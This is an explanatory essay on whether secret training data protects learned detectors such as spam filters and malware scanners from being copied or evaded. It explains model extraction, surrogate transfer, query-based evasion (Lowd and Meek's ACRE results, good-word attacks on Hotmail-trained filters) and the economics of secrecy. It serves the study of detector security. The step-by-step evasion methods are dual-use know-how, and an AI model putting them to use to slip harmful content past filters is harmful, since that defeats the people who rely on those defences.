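# Does hidden training data protect a learned detector from being copied or evaded?

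## What a detector can keep secret, and what copying and evading it involve

A detector is a program that sorts inputs into harmful and harmless. Spam filters and malware scanners are familiar examples. A newer kind, the prompt-injection detector, looks for text planted in a web page or message to make a language model act against its user's instructions. Some detectors use rules that people write by hand, such as lists of blocked words or the byte patterns ("signatures") of known malicious files. Others are learned, which means that an algorithm fits the decision rule to examples people have labelled harmful or harmless. Makers of learned detectors often keep those examples private, and defenders sometimes count this as protection against outsiders who want to copy the detector or get something harmful past it.

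*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes the move from rules to learning as the result of an arms race. Signature matching was good enough while attacks were few and simple. But a signature catches only what matches it, so attackers began making small changes ("che4p" for "cheap"), and defenders added learned detectors, which can generalise to variants that nobody has listed. A system can also run both, using signatures to filter out known attacks with little computation and the learned model to examine the rest.

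### One mail filter, built twice

Suppose a mail filter checks only whether each of five words occurs in a message. Its maker could build it as a published blocklist, which blocks any message containing "prize", "pills" or "transfer". Or the maker could label each message in a private collection of mail as spam or legitimate, then use an algorithm to choose a weight for each word and a constant.

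| Word | Published blocklist | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|
| prize | blocks | +3 |
| pills | blocks | +4 |
| transfer | blocks | +2 |
| meeting | no effect | −2 |
| thanks | no effect | −3 |
| (constant) | none | −1 |

The learned filter adds up the weights of the words that occur, adds the constant, and blocks the message if the total is zero or more. With *x* equal to 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the total is

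score = 3*x*(prize) + 4*x*(pills) + 2*x*(transfer) − 2*x*(meeting) − 3*x*(thanks) − 1.

These numbers are invented, but real filters have long used the general idea. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) explains that SpamBayes computes a spam score for each word from its occurrence in spam and in other mail.

Both filters block a message that promises a prize in return for a bank transfer. The blocklist finds a forbidden word, and the learned filter scores the message 3 + 2 − 1 = +4. If the same message also contains "meeting" and "thanks", the blocklist still stops it, but its score falls to −1 and the learned filter lets it through. The learned filter also passes a polite note from a bank ("transfer", "thanks"), which scores −2, while the blocklist would stop it. Both differences come from the form of the rule rather than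 from secrecy, since they would remain if the maker published all six numbers.

### What the maker can hide

Biggio and colleagues list five things that an attacker may or may not know. For the mail filter, these are the labelled mail, the choice of the five words (the features), the learning algorithm and the kind of rule it produces, the six fitted numbers (the parameters), and any feedback the filter gives. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study that broke a series of published defences for image classifiers, adds any randomness used at run time and whether outsiders may query the model at all. It argues that a convincing security claim must assume that the attacker at least knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. A defender may still assume that other things, including the training data, are hidden.

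A query is one input sent to a detector to see its answer. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spammer who opens a dummy account on a public mail system and sends test messages to it. The detector may return a label, such as "blocked" or "delivered", or a score, which is a number estimating how harmful the input is. In the mail filter, the label depends only on whether the score is above or below zero.

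Commercial prediction services have often returned a score with each label, usually as a confidence between 0 and 1. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found that nearly all the services they reviewed did this. In logistic regression, a standard way of fitting weights like those above, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so a score of +4 becomes 0.98 and a score of −1 becomes 0.27. An outsider with these confidences can tell how close a message came to passing, and could solve for all six numbers from six suitable queries. The paper distinguishes direct queries, in which the outsider supplies the feature values, from indirect ones, in which the outsider supplies a raw input and the service extracts the features. A spammer's queries are indirect, and the spammer may not know which five words matter.

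These secrets depend on one another. Anyone who obtained the private mail and knew the five words and the algorithm could refit the weights and get the same or nearly the same numbers. In a support vector machine, a common learning method, the weights are a weighted sum of the training examples. A finished model can also reveal properties of its training set. *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013) trained a second classifier to infer such properties from a model, and the method worked on an Internet traffic classifier and a speech recogniser.

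Hiding the training data can help against evasion only while the parameters are hidden too, because an evader who has the parameters gains nothing more from the data. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) fitted spam filters to 10,000 messages from a public collection. The filters had the same form as the toy one, but with 1,000 to 20,000 words instead of five. The researchers gave a simulated spammer every weight and the threshold, and noted that knowing the training mail would add no information. All of the test spam passed after the spammer had inserted or disguised 30 to 50 words per message, depending on the filter. The experiment was designed as a worst case, since real spammers do not start with the weights.

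A mail filter can be a classifier or a rule list, and either can be proprietary or public, which gives four possible versions. Comparing "our proprietary classifier" with "a public rule list" therefore changes both the type of filter and whether it is public.

| | Public | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list | The three blocked words, printed on a website | The same three words, kept on the maker's server |
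| Learned | The six numbers and the mail behind them, both published | The six numbers and the mail behind them, both private |

If the hidden learned filter proves harder to evade than the public rule list, the cause may be the secrecy or the learning, and further tests of that pair will not show which. Isolating the effect of secrecy requires a comparison within a row, either of a published blocklist with an unpublished one or of a published learned filter with an unpublished one. Comparing within a column isolates the effect of learning.

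Even the bottom row does not isolate the effect of keeping *training data* secret, because both the weights and the mail are hidden there. A clean test would compare two learned filters with the same features, the same algorithm and hidden weights, one trained on publicly available mail and the other on private mail of a similar kind. Researchers can build such a pair, but a customer choosing between products on the market usually cannot find one.

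### Copying the filter and getting past it

Tramèr and colleagues define model extraction as the attempt, by someone who can query a model, to learn another model that closely approximates it. The attacker's model is a surrogate, a stand-in for the target. How good a surrogate is depends on what its owner wants from it, and Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish two standards. For an input *x* with true answer *y*,

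accuracy = probability that surrogate(*x*) = *y*,

fidelity = probability that surrogate(*x*) = target(*x*).

An accurate copy and a faithful copy differ wherever the target makes mistakes. Suppose the private mail collection contained few notices from banks. A terse, harmless notice with "transfer" and none of the other four words scores 2 − 1 = +1, so the filter blocks it. An accurate copy would deliver the notice, while a faithful copy would block it too. A thief who wants a working spam filter without paying for one would prefer a copy without this error. Someone who wants to study the target before attacking it most needs the copy to reproduce the errors. Jagielski and colleagues call these motives theft and reconnaissance.

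A copy has the highest possible fidelity when it gives the same answer as the target on every possible input. Even then, its numbers can differ from the target's. For example, doubling all six numbers in the mail filter changes none of its labels.

Evading a detector takes much less than making either kind of copy. The evader needs an input that the detector passes and that still does its harm. For example, the spammer with the prize message sees only labels and doesn't know the weights. The original message scores +4, and the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to +2, and the filter still blocks the message. Adding "thanks" as well lowers the score to −1, and the message reaches the inbox with its fraudulent offer unchanged.

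The spammer now knows the filter's answer for three of the 32 possible combinations of the five words. A surrogate that fits all three answers is "block everything unless it contains both 'meeting' and 'thanks'". This is a poor copy. It disagrees with the filter on nine of the 32 combinations, including the one with none of the five words, which must describe a lot of ordinary mail. The spammer has still evaded the filter, although the surrogate is neither accurate nor faithful, and could have done so without a surrogate.

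A perfectly accurate copy would have misled this spammer. The altered message is still spam, so a copy that is always right would block it, and the spammer would think the attempt had failed. Evasion depends on the target's errors, which is why Jagielski and colleagues argue that fidelity is the standard that matters when the attacker plans to search for evading inputs on the surrogate and then try them on the target.

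Nelson and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of detectors, evasion can take far fewer queries than copying. These detectors divide the space of inputs into two regions, at least one of which is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Filters that add up weights belong to this family. The attacker starts with one input that the detector blocks and one that it passes, then looks for a passing input as close as possible to the blocked one, since a closer input means giving up less. If distance is measured by adding up the sizes of the changes to each feature, a search can come within any chosen factor of the optimum with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. Reconstructing the whole boundary can take exponentially many queries. The search leaves the detector's behavior unknown over large parts of the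 input space.

Their model also leaves out the training data. The attacker faces one fixed detector, so it makes no difference which examples produced it. But the result depends on assumptions that favor the attacker, who knows the features and may query any point in feature space. A spammer who has to write real messages and guess at the words can't do either with any confidence.

### What would count as the key

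Cryptographers agree that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, whose 1883 survey of military cryptography listed six requirements for a cipher system. The principle comes from his requirement that the enemy could steal the system without causing trouble. Another requirement was that the correspondents could easily change the keys. Claude Shannon later restated the principle as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, concludes more generally from the two requirements that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a designer should have few of them and be able to replace them easily.

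Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the principle to learned models in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They accept that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret, on two conditions. The defender must be able to generate a new secret efficiently if the old one leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about the secret. Randomness drawn afresh for each input meets both conditions, but a single random number added to every output fails the second, because the attacker can recover the number by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

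The mail filter's weights are hard to keep secret and hard to replace. An attacker can work them out by querying the filter, and if they leak, retraining it on the same mail produces roughly the same weights.

The training mail is a less clear case. Six numbers cannot hold thousands of messages, so most of the mail would stay private even if the whole filter leaked. But an evader has little use for the messages themselves. It helps more to know how they affected the weights, and an evader can learn that through queries. Replacing the training mail is the bigger difficulty. The maker would have to collect and label new mail, and if it came from the same sort of senders and recipients, "prize" would again get a positive weight and "thanks" a negative one. A message that got past the old filter might well get past the new one. Unlike a cryptographic key, which has no connection with the messages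 it protects, training data are useful to a detector only because they resemble the inputs it will receive.

A defender might instead treat some of the features as the key. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) proposes answering queries with a model trained on some of the features and keeping a second model, trained on others, hidden to catch attackers. It argues that this does not directly violate Kerckhoffs's principle, since only the importance of the features is hidden, not the features themselves. That seems a generous reading, because the defence still relies on keeping the second model secret, and after a leak the defender would need another, equally informative set of features.

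Other researchers have given classifiers a real key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) puts a secret transformation into the classifier and publishes everything else. It requires the transformation to be independent of the data so that nobody can learn it from the training set. In *The Taboo Trap* (2018), a method for detecting manipulated inputs, the key selects among transform functions, and the defender can change the key in response to attacks. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to transform each image before it enters the model. Replacing that key requires retraining the model, which is slower than issuing a new password, but the defender can reuse the same labelled images.

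## Three views on the value of keeping training data secret

Training data make a poor cryptographic key, but a defender may still gain something by hiding them. Some people think this secrecy gives real protection, some think it gives a false sense of security, and others think it delays attackers by an amount that depends on the circumstances. Few researchers hold any of these views without qualification, and one paper sometimes contains arguments for two of them.

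### Secrecy protects

The argument for secrecy is that publication lets attackers practise evading a detector unobserved. A spammer who reads the published blocklist from the mail filter example sees that "prize" is forbidden. If the list were longer and more complicated, the spammer could run it on a home computer and try thousands of variants of a message in an evening, and the defender would have no record of it. But if the filter runs on its maker's server and the weights and training mail are private, the spammer has to send real test messages, which require accounts and leave traces. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of research on attacks against machine learning, includes among the defences against probing both denying outsiders the classifier or its training data and detecting the probes. A defender can detect probes only if the attacker has to test on the defender's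 own system.

Secrecy also matters more for a detector than for most other models. Theft of a film recommender costs its owner money but doesn't change its recommendations, whereas a stolen spam filter may stop catching spam. Tramèr and colleagues call confidentiality critical to a spam or fraud detector's usefulness, because someone who learns the model can often evade it. *Attacks against machine learning: an overview*, a practitioner's account, lists spam filters among the models worth stealing, to use them or to optimise against them. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* accepts that hiding everything about the features and the model could ideally give complete security, but advises against depending on that.

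Training data seem like an especially safe secret because they never leave the maker. A customer who buys a malware scanner receives the trained detector but none of the examples used to train it. Even *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, which aimed to extract information about training sets, describes classifiers as very opaque and says it is difficult to infer anything useful from them.

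There is also an economic argument. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, maintain that people often exaggerate the practical threat of model theft, since the thief bears costs comparable to the victim's. They count a theft as successful only if it costs less than building the model. Suppose the owner used *n* examples and paid *c* to collect and *p* to label each one, while the thief sends *n*′ queries that cost *c*′ to collect and *p*′ to have answered. Leaving aside the cost of computing, theft pays only if

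*n*′(*c*′ + *p*′) < *n*(*c* + *p*).

The thief can bring *c*′ close to zero by sending made-up inputs instead of realistic ones. But the model's answers to made-up inputs may reveal little about how it treats realistic ones, so *n*′ rises. For the mail filter, a thief who already has realistic labelled mail can train a filter without stealing anything. A thief with realistic mail but no labels gains only the labels, and might get them more cheaply from paid annotators. A thief with no realistic mail cannot tell which queries are worth sending. If this is right, hiding the data protects the model because the data are the expensive part.

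I think this argument works better against a competitor than against a spammer. Shafran and colleagues study the theft of accurate models and do not cover high-fidelity copying. A spammer cares whether evasion earns more than it costs, not whether a copy costs less than the original. Shafran and colleagues also accept that an owner can do little to stop someone who can send unlimited queries.

### Secrecy is false comfort

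Sceptics reply that an attacker does not need the maker's data, because similar data will do. The harmful examples in a spam filter's training set are messages that spammers wrote, so spammers collectively had them before the defender did. *Wild Patterns* describes how defenders gather new spam and malware through honeypots, which are deliberately vulnerable online services. Harmless examples are harder to match, but anyone with an inbox has some ordinary mail, and anyone can download ordinary programs to compare with malware. The argument is weaker for bank fraud, since outsiders can't easily get other people's transactions.

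Similar data help an attacker because models trained on them tend to share weaknesses. According to *Wild Patterns*, an attacker can train a surrogate model on substitute data and craft inputs that evade it, and these inputs will also fool the target with high probability, an effect called "transfer". The first experiment to show this used the same learning algorithm for both models but different training data.

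The mail filter shows why transfer can work. Suppose a spammer fits a surrogate to other mail and gets weights of +2 for "prize", +3 for "transfer", −5 for "meeting" and −2 for "thanks", with a constant of −1. These numbers are also invented, and all four word weights differ from the target's.

| Words in the message | Surrogate's score | Target's score |
|---|---|---|
| prize, transfer | +4 (blocked) | +4 (blocked) |
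| prize, transfer, meeting | −1 (passed) | +2 (blocked) |
| prize, transfer, meeting, thanks | −3 (passed) | −1 (passed) |

To evade the target, a spammer has to keep changing a message after it first fools the surrogate, until the surrogate gives it a clearly negative score. This works because the surrogate's weights, though wrong, have the right signs, since "prize" is more common in spam and "thanks" in ordinary mail whichever collection the spammer uses. *Wild Patterns* recommends testing detectors against inputs that a model misclassifies with high confidence, partly because such inputs transfer better.

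The same survey also describes how some defenders tried to hide a model's gradient, which is the direction in which a change to the input alters the score fastest. Attackers got round this by training a surrogate and using its gradient instead.

An attacker can also learn from the detector's answers. Slides for a talk from Aalto University (2019) call prediction interfaces "oracles that leak information". Even a bare label leaks some information. The spammer who got the prize message through by adding "meeting" and "thanks" now knows that the combined weight of those two words is negative, without having seen the weights or any of the training mail.

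Tramèr and colleagues point out that a business selling predictions assumes its model will stay secret, and they report that this assumption failed for every service they investigated. Outsiders can sometimes learn about the training data too. When the researchers extracted a kernel logistic regression model, which incorporates training examples directly, they recovered significant information about individual examples.

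*Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (Zhang, Fang and Shi, 2021) gives the most direct warning. It considers a company that trains on in-house data and an attacker who has neither enough similar data nor a pre-trained model (one already fitted to other data) to start from. Extraction was much harder in these conditions but still possible, and the paper concludes that a company's models are vulnerable if their confidentiality rests only on the secrecy of its data. This doesn't rule out a defence that combines secrecy with other measures, and "possible" could mean anything from a crude imitation to a near-perfect copy. The Aalto slides also include the question of whether extraction attacks are realistic.

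### Secrecy buys time

Military planners hide their defences, while computer scientists often insist that there is no security through obscurity. Peter Swire, a law professor and former privacy official in the Clinton administration, tried to work out when each attitude is right. His example, in the draft *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), is a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser who comes down the path at night may well fall in, but one who survives will walk round the pit next time and can tell others where it is.

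Swire argues that how well a hidden defence works depends on whether attackers come once or repeatedly, how much they learn from each attack, and whether they share what they learn. He reduces these three factors to how closely each attack resembles a first attack. Firewalls do badly by this standard because attackers can probe them with little effort. Swire notes that the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers, so a trap that worked the first ten times would probably not keep working.

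Swire's 2004 article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, also considers how disclosure affects defenders. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary, Swire compares how much disclosure would help them with how much it would help attackers. The military has good reason to hide a troopship's position because disclosing it would mainly help attackers, but openness is better when it mainly helps defenders, for instance by letting outsiders find and repair flaws. Publishing a detector's training data could let attackers build surrogates, but it could also let other defenders correct wrong labels or train their own detectors.

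Swire wrote about computer security in general, but his three factors apply easily to a detector that outsiders can query.

- **Repetition.** A test message to a free mail account costs almost nothing. Paid queries can be cheap too: in 2016, Tramèr and colleagues found that Google's minimum price for access to a model whose owner charged for it was $0.50 per thousand. A blocked message does a spammer much less harm than the pit does a trespasser.
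- **Learning.** A score teaches more than a label. A detector that lets a suspicious message through and quietly flags the account teaches less still, at least for a while. Swire makes a similar distinction between the pit, which attackers discover by using the path, and a hidden camera, which they may never notice.
- **Sharing.** If every customer has the same detector, one spammer's discovery works against all of them. Swire found from interviews with security experts that knowledge of new attacks often spread surprisingly slowly, because many attackers followed scripts that they did not understand.

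Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, observes that the 2004 model ranks its factors only as high or low. One can turn them into a rough formula, though Swire does not:

days bought = *K* / (*L* × *q* × *a*).

Here *K* is how much attackers must learn from the detector to evade it, *L* is how much they learn from each query, *q* is the number of queries each attacker sends per day, and *a* is the number of attackers who pool their results. Suppose evasion takes 10,000 labels' worth of information. One attacker who sends 100 queries a day and sees only labels needs 100 days. Ten attackers who share their results need ten days. If the detector returns scores, and each score is worth ten labels, those ten attackers need one day. The formula unrealistically assumes that every answer is equally informative, but it shows how quickly the delay can shrink.

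Hiding the training data affects *K*. An attacker who has the data can train a surrogate, practice on it, and learn most of what they need before querying the detector. An attacker with only similar data has more left to learn from queries, and one with no data has the most. The benefit of hiding the data is the extra time this takes, which may be very little if the detector is easy to evade anyway, as in the earlier example, where the spammer needed three queries.

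Swire's critics raised problems that also apply to detectors. Shostack thought *L* was harder to estimate than Swire had suggested, and warned that defenders who set it too low would make bad decisions. In the formula, an estimate of *L* that is ten times too low makes the delay look ten times too long. Swire agreed in a comment that *L* was often hard to estimate. Shostack also suggested that an attacker may need only sufficient information rather than the best information, and Swire granted that there was less reason for secrecy to the extent that this was true. It is true of evasion, where one message that gets through may be enough.

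The security researcher Dave Aitel raised a different objection on the mailing list Full Disclosure. In *Re: Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) complained that Swire used "attack" for both looking for flaws in a program and breaking into somebody else's live system. The two differ because someone looking for flaws normally runs the program on their own machine, as many times as they like, and can return it to any earlier state. Swire answered that attackers sometimes lack continuous access to the software because it runs on another person's system, and Aitel acknowledged web applications as one of the few exceptions to his rule.

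Keeping training data secret protects a detector for much less time if its maker hands out copies. A mail filter on a provider's server falls under Aitel's exception, so its owner can count queries, charge for them or cut them off. The exception doesn't cover a malware scanner on a customer's laptop, because an attacker can buy a copy, disconnect it from the network and test files on it indefinitely, even if the training data remain private.

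Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post replying to Swire, argues that the important thing is to choose secrets carefully. Defenders can calculate how much work it would take to guess a random key, but not a secret algorithm. The post accepts that the military sometimes has no better option, since encryption can't protect a troopship crossing the ocean. The maker of a learned detector is in a somewhat similar position. It has to train the detector on some data, and can't calculate in advance how many more queries an attacker would need because that data is secret.

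Swire recommends changing a defence whenever the benefit of the change exceeds its cost, so that each attack is something like a first attack. He also suggests shipping software in many slightly different versions. Retraining a detector has this effect only if it changes which inputs get through, and retraining on new data of the same kind may not do that.

### Where the views disagree

The three views differ on four questions: how hard it is to work out a learned model, what copying it requires, how useful its training data is to an evader, and what difference it makes to train on attacks that anyone can download. People who think secrecy gives false comfort and people who think it delays attackers both expect a persistent attacker to succeed eventually, so only figures for the queries, money and time required can decide between them. The answers below are what each view implies.

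| Question | Secrecy protects | Secrecy is false comfort | Secrecy buys time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a hidden learned model harder to work out than a hidden rule list? | Yes. It has no short list of conditions to discover. | Not by much. Queries expose both, and scores may make the learned model easier. | It depends on how many queries each takes and how much each answer reveals. |
| What does an attacker need to train a copy? | The private data or a close match, at a cost near the maker's own. | Access to the detector and data from elsewhere. | Some mixture of data and queries. Worse data mean more queries. |
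| How much does knowing the training data help an attacker evade? | A great deal. Without the data, most attempts fail. | Little. A surrogate trained on similar data serves almost as well. | A lot at the first attempt, and less as the attacker learns from queries. |
| What happens when a maker trains a detector on published attacks? | The detector loses much of its protection, because attackers can rebuild it and rehearse in private. | Little changes, because attackers could already find similar data. | Attackers get a head start, so the maker has to add new data or change the detector sooner. |

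## Is a hidden learned model harder to work out than a hidden rule list?

Suppose the maker of the mail filter keeps both versions, the blocklist and the learned filter, on a server that returns only labels. A spammer knows the five words but not how either filter treats them. The spammer sends an empty message, which both filters deliver, and then five messages of one word each. Both filters block "prize", "pills" and "transfer" and deliver "meeting" and "thanks". If the spammer knows that the filter is a blocklist, these answers reveal the whole list. The same answers from the learned filter leave a lot unknown, including the fact that "meeting" and "thanks" together can outweigh "prize" and "transfer".

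So the learned filter is harder to reconstruct here but easier to evade, since those two words have no effect on the blocklist. A fair comparison therefore has to count the queries needed for reconstruction and evasion separately.

### Measuring the attacker's work

Earlier research on evasion had assumed an attacker who knows the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, instead assumed an attacker who has to experiment. Their attacker starts with one input that the detector blocks and one that it passes, and can then choose any combination of feature values and see how the detector labels it, which is called a membership query.

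The attacker also has an ideal input, such as the message that makes the best sales pitch, and every departure from it costs something. If *x*ᵃ is the ideal input and *aᵢ* is the cost of changing feature *i* by one unit, the adversarial cost of sending *x* instead is

*a*(*x*) = Σ *aᵢ* |*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*ᵃ|.

Costs are uniform when every *aᵢ* is 1. A spammer's cost is then the number of words added or removed. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any input that the detector lets through. For the message with "prize" and "transfer", no single change gets past the learned filter, but adding "meeting" and "thanks" does, so the minimal cost is 2. It is also 2 for the blocklist, because the spammer has to delete both forbidden words. If deleting a word from the sales pitch costs ten times as much as adding a harmless one, the minimal cost stays at 2 for the learned filter but rises to 20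 for the blocklist.

Lowd and Meek call a class of detectors ACRE learnable (for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") if some procedure can find a minimal-cost passing input for every detector in the class using polynomially many queries. The number of queries may grow with *n*, the number of features, and with the number of symbols needed to write down the detector and the two starting inputs. A class is ACRE *k*-learnable if some procedure with the same query limit always finds a passing input that costs at most *k* times the minimum.

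The name is a little misleading, since the attacker succeeds by finding one low-effort input that gets past the detector and may know very little about the rest of it. The definition applies whether a person wrote the rule or an algorithm fitted it, so it is useful for comparing handwritten and learned rules.

### Rule lists can be very easy or practically impossible

An attacker can work out some hand-written rules with few queries. One example is a conjunction, such as "block if the message contains a link and an attachment and does not come from a known sender". The attacker starts from a blocked message and reverses one feature at a time. If a reversal gets the message through, that feature belongs to the rule. With *n* features this takes *n* queries. An ordinary blocklist is a disjunction (this word or that word), and the attacker can reconstruct it in equally few queries by starting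 from a passing message, as the spammer did with the five words.

Rules about combinations of words take longer to work out. A monotone *k*-DNF lists groups of at most *k* words, such as "prize" with "transfer" or "pills" with "cheap", and blocks any message that contains all the words in at least one group. Many signature lists have roughly this form. Lowd and Meek's attacker tests every possible group, which takes on the order of *n*^*k* queries.

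If the hidden rule can be any Boolean formula, meaning any conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not", no efficient procedure is guaranteed to find the attacker's best input that passes the detector. Lowd and Meek prove this with a detector that passes exactly two inputs and blocks all others. Its maker can write the rule in a length proportional to *n*, the number of yes-or-no features in an input. The attacker already has one of the two passing inputs but would prefer the other. Each blocked query rules out only one of the 2^*n* combinations of features, so the attacker can do no better than guess.

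This detector works like a password check. It nearly meets cryptographers' conditions for a good secret, because the maker can easily replace the secret input at any time and queries reveal almost nothing about it. But it would be useless as a mail filter, because it would block nearly all legitimate mail.

In the reverse case, the detector blocks only two exact inputs, like a list of fingerprints of known malicious files. An outsider who has one of the blocked files still needs an exhaustive search to find the other, but almost any change to the file gets it past the detector. A rule list can therefore be nearly impossible to reconstruct and still give almost no protection against evasion.

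### Detectors that add up weights

A detector like the learned mail filter is called a linear classifier. Lowd and Meek's results depend on whether the features are continuous, such as a sum of money, or Boolean, such as whether a word is present.

With continuous features, the attacker starts with the blocked input and changes its features one by one to match the passing input until the label flips. The feature that flipped it must have a nonzero weight. The attacker adjusts that feature until the input is almost exactly on the boundary. The attacker then runs a line search on each remaining feature, moving it until the label changes and repeatedly halving the interval in which the change occurs. If one feature has to move by 2 units to change the label and another by 6, the first has three times the weight.

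These searches recover all the weights to any desired precision, up to a common scale. Evasion then requires changing only the feature with the greatest weight relative to the cost of changing it. Lowd and Meek prove that linear classifiers with continuous features are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable for any positive ε, so an attacker who sends enough queries can come within 1% of the minimal cost, or closer. The theorem allows a feature to take any value, which helps the attacker, but real quantities have limits. For example, a message with a transfer of minus £4,000 would look odd.

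Line searches don't work on Boolean features, because a word is either present or absent. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a particular word ever affects the verdict is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Suppose four words have weights of 3, 5, 9 and 0.5, and the filter blocks any total above 11. The three larger weights can add up to 0, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14 or 17. Adding 0.5 never moves any of these totals past 11, so the fourth word never changes the verdict. If the threshold were 12, the fourth word would matter, because a total of 3 + 9 = 12 passes and 12.5 is blocked. With *n* words there can be 2^*n* totals to check. Secrecy doesn't cause this difficulty, because the problem is still hard for someone who has all the weights.

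Evasion avoids the problem. Under uniform costs, Boolean linear classifiers are ACRE 2-learnable, so the attacker can always find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. In the mail filter, suppose the spammer knows that a message with only "meeting" and "thanks" gets through. It differs from the ideal prize message in four words. The spammer undoes these changes one at a time and keeps each reversal that still passes:

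- Putting back "prize" gives a score of −3, which passes.
- Putting back "transfer" gives −1, which passes.
- Taking out "meeting" gives +1, so the spammer restores it.
- Taking out "thanks" gives +2, so the spammer restores it.

The spammer then tries to replace the two remaining changes with a single different one, deleting "prize", deleting "transfer" or adding "pills", and the filter blocks all three. After seven queries the spammer has a message that passes with the fewest possible changes. The factor of 2 comes from the replacement step. If some passing message needed fewer than half as many changes, its most helpful change would help more than the two least helpful changes in the current message combined, and the spammer would have found that replacement.

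### The count for 1,000 features

The following figures assume 1,000 features and use the main term of each result. A line search narrows an interval to about a millionth of its width in 20 queries and about a billionth in 30.

| Hidden detector | Queries to reconstruct it |
|---|---|
| Conjunction, or plain blocklist | 1,000 |
| Rule list of word pairs (monotone 2-DNF) | about 500,000 |
| Rule list of groups of up to three words (monotone 3-DNF) | about 167 million |
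| Linear model, continuous features, labels only | 20,000 to 30,000 |
| Linear model that returns scores | 1,001 |

The figure for word pairs comes from the 499,500 ways to choose two words out of 1,000. An attacker who knows nothing about the list needs about that many queries in the worst case, because each pair may or may not be on the list and one label can settle at most one pair. A short list might take far fewer queries. If the attacker knows that the list has exactly 100 pairs, the same counting argument gives a minimum of only about 1,400.

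In the last row, the attacker uses scores to solve for the weights, as with the six numbers of the mail filter. *Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, says this generally takes *D* + 1 queries for *D* features. A plain blocklist computes no score, so its maker can't leak one by accident.

The table shows that a learned detector, despite having no short list of conditions, is easier to reconstruct than a long secret list of word pairs, though harder than a plain blocklist. A linear model has 1,001 numbers, whereas a rule list over the same words can contain hundreds of thousands of independent entries. The linear figure doesn't apply to Boolean features, because the attacker can't use line searches to recover the weights.

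Evading a secret list also takes less work than reconstructing it. Suppose a 50-word message triggers a single pair on the list. An attacker can find one of the two words in that pair within 50 queries by deleting each word in turn, but would still know almost nothing about the other pairs.

### Spam filters trained on private mail

Lowd and Meek tested the Boolean attack on two filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter, which sets each weight by comparing how often a word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The other was a maximum entropy filter, a form of logistic regression. Each had almost 290,000 features. Lowd and Meek set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to inconsistent labelling.

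The simulated spammer never saw the weights, and for most of the search could change only words from a fixed list. The list was either 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words that the filter used. The researchers ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

| Filter and word list | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
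|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

For every combination, at least half of the messages found were within 17% of the minimal cost. The worst cost 50% more than the minimum, while the theorem's upper limit is 100% more. These figures exclude runs in which the attack could not start because the spammer found no single word that flipped the label. That happened in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of runs against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually recover by editing the subject line or starting from another pair of messages.

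Knowing which words were common in the private mail didn't help, since the random list did about as well. This is only slight evidence about the value of training data, because a list of common words is a small part of what the mail could reveal. The choice of learning algorithm made a clearer difference. Both filters learned from the same hidden messages, but evading naive Bayes took more than twice as many queries as evading the maximum entropy filter. Lowd and Meek attribute this to the maximum entropy filter having more heavy weights, so that a few words could supply most of the change in score needed to evade it.

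Even 9,000 queries is a lot for disguising one message. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek used the same Hotmail data to study lists of harmless words that a spammer could add to any message. They estimated how many of these words it would take to get half of the currently blocked spam through.

| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
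| From public text, with no queries | 112 words | 149 words |
| First suitable words found by querying | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Best words found by querying | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

For the attack without queries, the researchers looked for words that were common in a public collection of text and rare in a public archive of spam. The best collection against naive Bayes was newswire from 1987, and the best against maximum entropy was a word count of Usenet discussions from 1992. Both were more than a decade older than the filters' training mail. These results somewhat overstate how well the attack would work in practice, since a spammer without queries wouldn't know which collection to use. The newswire list would have needed 735 words against maximum entropy.

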